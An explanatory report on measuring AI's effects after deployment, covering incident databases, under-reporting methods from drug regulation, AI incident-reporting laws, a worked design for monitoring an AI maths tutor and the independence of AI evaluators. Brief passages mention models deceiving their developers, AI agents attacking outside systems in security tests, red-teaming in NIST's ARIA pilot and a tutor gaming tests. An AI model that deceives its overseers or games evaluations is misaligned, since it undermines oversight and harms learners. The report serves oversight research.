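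The regulator was right not to wait for the crash rate to rise. A near miss that keeps happening after a fix is good evidence of a fault, even if no one is injured. Incident databases are useful here because they can include near misses. The OECD monitor recorded an earlier recall over the same fault in *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026).

### What drug regulators do about missing reports

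Drug regulators have dealt with underreporting for decades. Doctors and patients send in reports of suspected side effects, but most side effects are never reported. To find out how many are missing, researchers compare the reports with a fuller count, for example by going through every patient record in a hospital. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

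Where no full count exists, two incomplete lists can sometimes substitute for one. Suppose one list has 200 cases and another has 300, with 60 on both. The second list caught 60 of the first list's 200, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all cases, its 300 cases imply a total of 1,000:

total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both = (200 × 300) ÷ 60 = 1,000

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. This assumption is badly wrong for the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor because both draw on the news. A famous case will be on both lists and an unpublicised one on neither, so the calculation would make the record look much more complete than it is. A survey asking people about harms from AI would provide a better second list.

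Drug regulators also look for patterns that they can find without knowing how many people take each drug. They can compare the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for other drugs. If 20 of 100 reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 50 of 1,000 for the rest, the ratio is 20% ÷ 5% = 4. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is a "signal" if there are three or more cases and the result passes a statistical test. Regulators treat a signal as a reason to investigate, not as a finding that the drug causes harm.

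The blood thinner dabigatran shows why. After the drug was approved in 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received many reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, the older alternative, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known this for half a century and had little reason to report it. The FDA turned to insurance and health records, which show how many people took each drug, and in 2012 found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin. It left its recommendations unchanged. A larger study in 2014 found fewer strokes and deaths with dabigatran but more bleeding in the gut, so the reports were partly right.

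In the latest batch at the AI Incident Database, 11 cases concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks, and at least eight of them name ChatGPT or one of its models. ChatGPT may be worse than its rivals at handling people in crisis, or it may have more users and be the name reporters recognise. Checking would require the kind of data the FDA had for dabigatran, including how many people use each product and what happened to them.

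### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on news. Several laws now require it, though the broadest of them has little practical effect yet:

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | What | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies since August 2026, but the high-risk rules wait until December 2027 or August 2028 |
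| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers, to the European Commission | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency services office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
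| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models, to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The reporting duty in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* covers incidents that AI causes "directly or indirectly". It applies to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help the police, areas where news coverage is thin. But a week before the duty was due to start, the EU postponed much of the law around it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amended *Article 113* doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but it does list the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty seems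 to have almost nothing to apply to until the new dates.

Hiring software that reaches the market before December 2027 may stay outside the EU's AI Act indefinitely unless its maker substantially changes it, according to Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act (quoted in Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). That gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid substantial changes.

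The EU did not delay the duties on the largest general-purpose models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the reporting deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, including mental health. A developer that suspects its chatbot contributed to a suicide would have ten days to report it.

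California's law is narrower. It covers catastrophic harm, models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, and deaths or injuries that result from a stolen or uncontrollable model. A chatbot that encouraged one person's delusions would not normally qualify. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

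These laws should improve incident counts, but none of them makes a company report how often people use its system. Regulators, like readers of the public databases now, will therefore be unable to calculate how often incidents occur relative to use. Reports may well jump when a new duty begins because companies have started to file them. Requiring usage figures with each report would add fairly little extra work, since companies already have the data.

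### Harms that never become incidents

Researchers can estimate under-reporting and scale up the count to correct for it, but this doesn't work for some harms, which produce no reports because no single case looks like a harm. For these, the chance of a report in the formula is zero, so the count stays at zero however many people use the system and however much it hurts them.

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks. These are common anyway among older people with arthritis, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one. The decisive evidence came from randomised trials and studies of health records, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

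AI's effects on learning are even harder to report, because there is no distinct event to record, such as a heart attack. A pupil who scores 60% on an exam instead of 65% will blame a hard paper or too little revision. The pupils in the Turkish maths trial didn't notice that they had learned less.

Financial losses can also go unreported when they are spread across many people. Only five of the latest 148 cases in the AI Incident Database concern employment, pricing or profiling. One is an allegation that pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. If such software cost ten million drivers $40 a year each, the total would be $400 million, far more than the loss in any of the deepfake scams in the same batch. But a driver who pays about 80 cents more a week can't distinguish that from an ordinary change in the price of petrol.

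## How a continuous monitoring programme would work

Finding harms that nobody reports requires regularly measuring how people are doing. Organisations that monitor AI after release usually measure something narrower, such as whether the system still works.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied what they monitor and what they find difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops in spring 2025, which had 33, 26 and 157 attendees. They sorted monitoring into six categories, shown here with examples for an AI maths tutor:

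| Category | Question | Example for a maths tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are its answers still correct after an update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does it cope when whole classes log in at once? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do pupils understand its hints? |
| Security | Does it resist attacks and misuse? | Can pupils trick it into doing their homework? |
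| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Does it handle pupils' data legally? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do pupils end up knowing more maths? |

The last category comes closest to covering whether AI leaves people better off. Organisations have no agreed way to measure benefits to people, and one question at the workshop was how to define impact. Incident logs miss harms that are small for each person but affect thousands. Developers also can't track what happens to open-weight models, which one attendee called "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

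Rao and colleagues study only AI systems and the components that interact directly with them, leaving out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI. This kept the study manageable, but the scope is a poor fit for a category about human flourishing. For example, a company could monitor its AI tutor in all the ways the study covers and still not know whether pupils were learning.

### Choosing and measuring an outcome

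Suppose an education ministry plans to give an AI maths tutor to 400 secondary schools and wants to know how it affects learning. The ministry should start by asking pupils, parents and teachers what they want from it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to turn the answers into something measurable. In its example, a rail company wants AI to help screen job applicants, and managers worry that staff will lose skills. This worry becomes the construct "over-reliance", and evaluators then list behaviour that would indicate it.

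For the tutor, people might say they want pupils to solve problems alone, remember the methods a year later and keep trying when a problem is hard. They probably wouldn't list minutes spent with the tutor, although the supplier already has that number.

Next, the ministry records a baseline before the tutor arrives, preferably over several terms. With only one earlier measurement, it couldn't distinguish a fall caused by the tutor from one that had already begun. A baseline from before AI is harder to get, because many pupils already use chatbots at home. The ministry could give today's pupils an exam paper from 2019 and compare their results with the 2019 results, but the pandemic and curriculum changes would also affect the comparison.

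The ministry then needs several measures of learning that are unlikely to have the same errors. It could use a supervised test without AI, a similar test six months later, and a short conversation in which the pupil explains a solution to a teacher. Tests cover a narrow range of skills, while teachers may overrate confident talkers. The ministry should report the measures separately. If test scores hold steady while pupils get worse at explaining their methods, an average of the two would hide the most useful finding.

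### Keeping a comparison group

Every term, the ministry tests a random sample of pupils in all 400 schools, including pupils who never use the tutor. How often to measure depends on how fast the outcome can change. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. For learning, a test each term is enough, but the supplier might check the tutor's answers for errors every day.

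*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework for evaluating AI where people use it, suggests recruiting extra non-users and giving their responses more weight. The extra recruitment is a good idea because it makes comparisons more precise, but it can leave non-users over-represented. If non-users are 20% of pupils but 50% of the sample, an estimate for all pupils has to give each non-user less weight. Non-users need more weight only if they are still under-represented after the extra recruitment.

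With permission from pupils and parents, the ministry can link the tutor's logs to test results. It could then see whether pupils who ask for full answers learn less than those who ask for hints, although struggling pupils may ask for full answers more often. Families who agree may also differ from those who refuse, so the ministry should compare the consenting pupils' average score with their school's average. *CIRCLE* also recommends collecting as little data as possible and using it only for the stated purpose, so that monitoring doesn't become surveillance of individual pupils.

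To estimate what the tutor itself does, the ministry staggers its introduction. All 400 schools get the tutor eventually, but a random draw decides when:

| Term | Schools with the tutor | Schools still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 |

Because the schools are compared within the same term, a hard exam or a flu outbreak affects both groups. Schools may also be more willing to wait for the tutor than to be refused it permanently. But no comparison group remains by the fourth term, so some schools would have to wait longer for slow effects to be detected. Pupils in the waiting schools can still use chatbots at home, so the design measures the effect of adding this tutor, not of AI as a whole.

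*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also recommends comparing outcomes with and without AI, and suggests a shadowing study, in which evaluators see the AI's output but nobody acts on it. This would suit software that marks essays, since a teacher's mark could still be the one that counts, but not an AI tutor, which has no effect until a pupil uses it.

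### Deciding what counts as a warning

Before it sees any results, the ministry should decide what would make it investigate. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes estimating the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit and intervening when that risk gets too high.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, illustrates the need for a clear limit. The news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. Its developer replied that it was fair because its scores were equally well calibrated for different groups. Both sides used the same data but defined fairness differently. A ministry that picks its definition of harm after seeing the scores can similarly choose whichever one suits it.

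For example, the ministry might decide that the smallest fall worth acting on is 0.1 standard deviations, which would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 46th. It would make its samples large enough to detect a fall of that size. It would investigate whenever scores on supervised tests were lower in schools with the tutor than in schools still waiting for it, by more than chance would explain.

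A warning doesn't identify the cause. One company may have built the underlying model and another the tutor, while each school chooses its own settings. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can usually see only the part it manages. Scores might have fallen because of a model update, or because teachers had cut back on written practice. A shared record of every update and change of settings would help investigators tell these explanations apart.

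Developers should then use the findings to improve their tests before release. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI-written code that works but that users often misunderstand. Once monitoring has revealed this problem, developers can test whether code is readable as well as whether it runs.

Suppose the linked logs show that pupils learn least when the tutor gives them the answer after repeated requests. The developer could add a test in which a simulated pupil keeps asking, much as ImpactBench does. The ministry could then check whether versions of the tutor that pass this test lead to better exam results.

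### How many people it takes

Rare harms need very large samples. Suppose the share of people with some serious problem, such as severe dependence on a chatbot, rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. Among 50 million users, that is 50,000 more people. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise that has happened, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one, the number of people needed in each wave of the survey is

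n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.010 and 0.011, this gives 7.85 × 0.0208 ÷ 0.000001, or about 163,000 people. Larger changes need far fewer:

| Change in the rate | People needed in each wave |
|---|---|
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 1.0% to 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 |

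An ordinary survey of 5,000 people would find about 50 cases in the first wave and 55 in the second. Counts of that size typically vary by about seven by chance, so the survey would detect the rise less than a tenth of the time. A result of "no significant change" would therefore be almost no evidence that the rate had stayed the same.

Interviewing the same people in both waves reduces the number needed if the problem tends to persist. With a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two answers, the number falls to about 82,000. That is still more people than most survey budgets allow, so hospital records or other registers that already cover millions of people are better for tracking rare harms. Surveys can track common outcomes and large changes.

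Interviewing more people doesn't correct errors caused by who chooses to answer, so even a huge survey can be wrong about a change this small. If people with the problem become 10% more willing to answer, relative to everyone else, the measured rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1% even though the true rate hasn't changed.

Changes are harder to detect in small groups. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, a survey wave of 163,000 people includes only about 3,300 of its members. Their rate would have to rise from 1.0% to about 1.8% for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise to 1.1% would take 163,000 members of that group, so a programme meant to track the group has to recruit many more of them or look for larger changes.

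Comparing averages, such as mean exam scores, takes fewer people. Detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 pupils on each side if their scores are independent. But pupils in the same school share teachers and neighbourhoods, so their scores tend to be similar. If a tenth of the variation in scores is between schools, and the ministry tests 100 pupils in each, it has to multiply the sample by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, to about 17,100 pupils from 171 schools on each side.

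The staggered plan reaches this number only in the second term, when it has 200 schools on each side. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores would reduce the number needed and make the other terms more useful.

Measuring many outcomes also makes false alarms more likely. If the ministry tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the tutor affects none of them, the ministry still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Over the three terms with a comparison group, it should expect three false alarms. Someone who tested all 809 ImpactBench metrics for changes in this way would expect about 40.

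A stricter significance level, 5% divided by 20, would keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but the sample needed to detect the rise from 1.0% to 1.1% would grow from 163,000 to about 310,000. The first sample can be smaller if the programme names two or three main outcomes in advance and treats warnings from the rest as leads to check in a new sample, where only about one false alarm in 20 would appear again.

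### Keeping measures useful once people know them

Because of Goodhart's law, the ministry's test will become less informative once schools and suppliers prepare for it. The ministry could write 300 questions and give each pupil 30, so that no pupil sees most of the test. Each year it could publish and replace a third of the questions, keeping the rest so that results remain comparable.

The programme could also hold back some questions that no supplier or teacher has seen. If scores rise on the familiar questions but not on these, the tutor is probably preparing pupils for the test rather than teaching them more maths. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the questions, which is one reason to publish them once they are no longer in use.

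The measures also need regular audits against the outcome itself. Suppose pupils average 74% on the tutor's built-in quizzes, which cost nothing to collect. The ministry gives 500 randomly chosen pupils a supervised version, and they score an average of 9 points less than on their own quizzes. The corrected average for everyone is then

74 − 9 = 65

If the gap was only 3 points the year before, the quizzes are becoming a worse guide to what pupils know. The ministry should calculate the gap separately for heavy and light users of the tutor, because a single correction would be wrong for both groups if AI inflates only the heavy users' scores.

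Sometimes the definition of the outcome has to change as well. Weidinger and colleagues describe how car safety first focused on drivers' mistakes and later on how well a car protects people in a crash. European regulators then extended it to pedestrians and cyclists. A ministry that began by measuring maths might similarly find that it also needs to measure whether pupils still ask each other for help.

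A monitoring programme is unlikely to discover an unexpected effect from a questionnaire written beforehand. Open-ended interviews are better, and finding a new effect takes far fewer people than measuring a small change in it. If an AI tutor affects 5% of pupils in some unexpected way, 60 randomly chosen interviewees have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That pupil may not mention the effect, so interviewers should also talk to parents and teachers. Random selection matters because, as a NIST workshop attendee warned, most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

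### Proposals and trials so far

Researchers have tried many parts of this programme separately. In their maths trial, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes to AI tutors, and Anthropic has linked survey answers to usage logs. Most proposals for combining the parts have not been carried out.

Weidinger and colleagues argue for better evaluation of generative AI by drawing on experience with drugs, cars and aircraft, but they don't test it in their paper. Their best example is a US database of suspected vaccine side effects, which helped researchers discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. That discovery led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. The comparison has limits, because a vaccine has one purpose, while generative AI, as they acknowledge, is unusually open-ended and unpredictable.

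*Reality Check*, a 2025 position paper by Schwartz and colleagues, proposes field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system over days or weeks, with random assignment and blinding. It also proposes shared testing hubs that would bring together experts from universities, companies and civil society. The paper does not report a trial of these proposals.

*CIRCLE* has the most complete design, with six stages that run from asking people what matters to monitoring the results. Its main example is a school where people worry that teachers rely too much on a chatbot. Evaluators would count how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against the learning goals, then track changes among individual pupils and teachers and across classrooms, schools and districts. The school is only an illustration, so nobody yet knows whether the stages work together or what they would cost.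 *CIRCLE* expects the process to be slower and more expensive than automated tests. It suggests that validated simulated users could eventually help, but in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients poorly predicted what real people did.

NIST has tried part of its design. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications helped people plan trips, plan meals or learn about a television series without spoilers. Spoilers stood in for information that an AI system should keep private, so NIST could study leaks without exposing real secrets.

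ARIA tested applications with scripted prompts, with red teamers who tried to make them fail, and with field testers who used them normally. Seven annotators then judged 508 conversations. In 111 of 964 judgements, the annotator could not tell whether an application had broken its rules.

NIST combines annotators' judgements and testers' opinions in a measurement tree, a method that *Branching Out* (2025) sets out formally. Small scores feed into larger ones until a single number remains. NIST (2025) gives three examples, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

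| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because they did different tasks. For each application, though, the type of test made a large difference to the risk score. Scripted prompts gave the lowest score for two applications and the highest for the third, so no fixed correction would turn a scripted result into a field result.

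The overall score in each example equals the worst of the three scores. This is a cautious way to combine them, but it hides disagreements. For the television application, field testers' answers produced a risk score of 5.00 and annotators' judgements produced 3.58. For trip planning, the testers' score was lower than the annotators', at 1.67 against 3.06. Anyone fixing either application would need the separate scores.

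ARIA's field test involved real people but didn't measure what happened to them afterwards. In a questionnaire, testers said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but not whether they cooked it or whether it made them ill. Testers used an AI application in every session, so there was no comparison group without AI. NIST also planned to use far fewer field testers than in a full evaluation.

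The first full evaluation was due in spring 2025, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*. The documents listed on NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page cover the design, the pilot and a workshop, but no full evaluation. In September 2026 NIST published a manual that other organisations could use to plan their own ARIA-style evaluations.

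## Who should measure, with what access and what safeguards

An education ministry can run a trial in its own schools, but it can't see what pupils ask a chatbot at home unless the chatbot's provider agrees to share the conversations. The provider, in turn, doesn't have the pupils' exam results. In employment and health too, one organisation usually knows how people use AI and another knows how they fare.

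### Proposals for governments to measure AI

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI. Facial recognition, deepfakes and recommendation systems had spread before governments knew enough to respond. Governments track inflation continuously, but they learned about AI mostly by convening experts occasionally, which was too slow.

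Whittlestone and Clark's proposal covers both systems already in use and progress in research. Its main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. NIST tested more than a hundred systems the following year. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make these occasional audits continuous, because companies keep updating their products. They also wanted governments to publish rankings to push companies to compete on fairness, though companies would then have an obvious reason to game the rankings.

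Governments would start with small pilots, such as tracking which economically important tasks people use AI for. Each pilot would meet a need that some part of government already has, because the most likely failure is that policymakers don't use the measurement body's numbers. Outside researchers could do some of the work, but governments would set the goals and keep the core data and tools.

Whittlestone and Clark ruled out giving governments more access than an ordinary customer has, or creating new datasets that might infringe privacy. These limits make the proposal easier to accept but leave much of what matters unmeasured. For example, a customer can test whether an AI tutor gives answers away, but can't find out how many pupils ask for them.

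The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), written for the UK, suggests that the government could compel companies to disclose confidential information. Its list of things to measure includes loss of skills among users. It proposes three pilots: a national record of AI harms, including cases that regulators know about but the press doesn't; regular data on computing power; and advance notice of large training runs. It also describes the Office for National Statistics as well placed to check whether predicted changes in jobs are happening.

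Since then, governments have built more capacity to test models than to measure their effects. Britain and the United States have each set up a body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The EU has adopted something like the third pilot by requiring developers to notify the European Commission when a model reaches the AI Act's computing threshold. Newer proposals often have the same focus. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, but these reports would not measure social effects such as whether pupils are learning less.

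Whittlestone and Clark predicted that, if governments did nothing, companies would fund measurement that served their commercial interests. This has partly come true. The most detailed figures on how people use chatbots come from OpenAI and from Anthropic, where Clark works.

Governments may not always need new laws to measure AI's effects better. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already authorizes ongoing evaluation. For example, a public body buying an AI tutor could require access to usage data in the contract, though that wouldn't help evaluate a free chatbot that teenagers use at home.

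### What each organisation can see

| Who measures | What they can see | Incentives | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Conversations and tasks, but little of what happens afterwards | To look good and sell the product | Can change the product and choose what to publish |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | To carry out their legal mandate, within a budget and under political pressure | Can compel disclosure and restrict products |
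| Statistics agencies | Jobs, pay and other outcomes for whole populations, but seldom AI use | To protect a reputation for neutral, consistent figures | Can link official records and make firms answer some surveys |
| Universities | What companies, agencies and volunteers share | To publish new findings, more than to repeat old measurements | Very few |
| Private evaluators | The models and documents that clients provide | To keep clients | Only what the contract allows |

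It is hard to measure AI's effects on society without developers, because they have the usage data. But Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that create and sell AI also help design its evaluations, which serve as marketing too.

Regulators can demand access that other auditors have to request. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a survey in which auditors complained that companies refused audits and that non-disclosure agreements kept auditors from publishing. A regulator with the right powers can overcome both problems, though it could audit only a fraction of the systems in use. Some regulators also run "sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision. These typically take at least six months to set up and are unlikely to reveal effects on a whole market.

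Universities can study questions that companies would rather avoid, but they often need the companies' permission. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, a review of seven AI companies' policies, describes how companies can restrict researchers' accounts and block requests meant to find faults.

The Danish study of chatbots and pay, which linked workers' survey answers to official records, is a good model for combining sources of data. But it relied on workers to describe their own chatbot use. Developers' logs would be more accurate, and a regulator could require developers to supply them.

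### How voluntary disclosure can shrink

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much people use its model and in which countries. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

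Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition had new indicators and included some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14. The researchers also had to gather information on six companies themselves, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted a report. But most companies in both editions also scored lower, with Meta losing 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. The clearest evidence of a real decline is information that companies stopped publishing. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and it was still one of the three highest scorers.

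Much of the improvement in 2024 happened because researchers asked for it. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, but nothing obliged them to do so again. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. IBM scored 95, so fuller disclosure is feasible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

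The index counts companies' disclosures but doesn't measure whether they are useful. Even so, its history shows the risk of monitoring AI with figures that companies volunteer, because slow effects take years of data to detect and a company can stop publishing a figure after one year.

### What European law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Each company must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A maker of hiring software would have to watch for declining accuracy, but wouldn't have to find out how rejected applicants fared.

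The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so the duties to monitor systems and report incidents apply to little yet. Even once the rules take effect, coverage will be uneven. They would probably cover an AI tutor that assesses pupils and steers their learning, but not a general chatbot that pupils use for homework.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers the right to apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their research must concern risks to European society, which can include effects on mental health. A national regulator decides on each application, and the company can ask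 for changes to the request to protect trade secrets or security.

This right covers chatbots only in part. It may cover a chatbot built into a designated social network or search engine. A stand-alone chatbot would have to qualify as a platform or search engine itself, and the Commission would have to designate it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold for designation. But if the Commission designated only the search feature, researchers might still have no right to data on other conversations, such as those in which people ask for advice about a breakup.

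### California's rules for evaluators

California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may evaluate AI. The first sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems and models. The governor signed it on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

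Neither will have much immediate effect. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that California has until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the registry.

After AI agents attacked outside computer systems during security tests, Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state needed stronger rules. The group published its recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they include state safety standards, a power to order dangerous models shut down, and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors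 and could revoke their licences. None of these recommendations is law yet, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

The expert report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out job loss, discrimination and children's mental health. It argues that a system of accredited auditors would make it easier to evaluate models for other harms. That seems right for bias, which evaluators can test much as they test dangerous capabilities. The argument is less convincing for effects on learning or loneliness. Evaluators have to follow people for months to measure those, and a firm that is good at getting a model to write malicious code may not know how to run a trial in schools.

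### Evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. But an evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting the company that hires it. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with AI companies.

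Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* compares this to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop around for the credit rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. California's experts suggest that state officials could assign evaluators to companies. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to give several outside groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff and full control over what those groups publish.

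Anthropic has also proposed legal terms for evaluators, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) sets out. Evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer. They would read its unredacted risk report and publish a review, including their view of whether the redactions were appropriate. They would have to keep trade secrets but could otherwise criticise the developer freely. These are strong terms, but the developer itself would still hire the evaluator.

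An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in 2013, suggests that such reforms can work. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

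The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the source of the money mattered. Pollution is also easier to recheck, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while nobody has an instrument that measures the true risk of an AI model. Exam scores and employment are easier to recheck than AI risk too, which is another reason to measure outcomes.

There also need to be enough evaluators to assign. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* notes that the body overseeing American financial auditors employs about 800 people, probably more than the whole field of AI assurance. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and wants the field to grow.

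Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warned that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which is a risk of making evaluation compulsory. Still, a regulator would need both tests against a defined standard and broader investigations. CDT (2025) argues that the tests make it easier to trigger action, such as keeping a product off the market, while the investigations can reveal where established methods fall short.

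### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators produce useful results now that companies have promised them access. Access to a company's models and documents can reveal a lot about its precautions. METR, for instance, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing unpublished examples. Such access is much less useful for finding out what happens to users, because even a complete set of conversations contains no exam results or comparison group.

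Evaluators also need to settle their method before seeing the results. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how testing can become less rigorous in the rush before a launch. A company might plan ten runs of a test, lose three to technical faults and report the results of five. Readers couldn't tell whether the company left out the other two because they were unflattering. The essay recommends that third parties run these tests using a standard method. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, sets out reporting principles meant to make different evaluators' results comparable.

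### Monitoring AI without monitoring people

The data that would reveal most about AI's effects are also very private. A database linking chatbot conversations to school, health and employment records could answer many open questions. It would also let anyone with access look up what a particular person had confided to a chatbot before losing a job.

Even if data is collected with good intentions, others can later demand it for their own purposes. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. Fear of being watched could also distort the measurements. If people stop asking chatbots about depression because they expect the government to find out, distress will appear to fall even if it hasn't.

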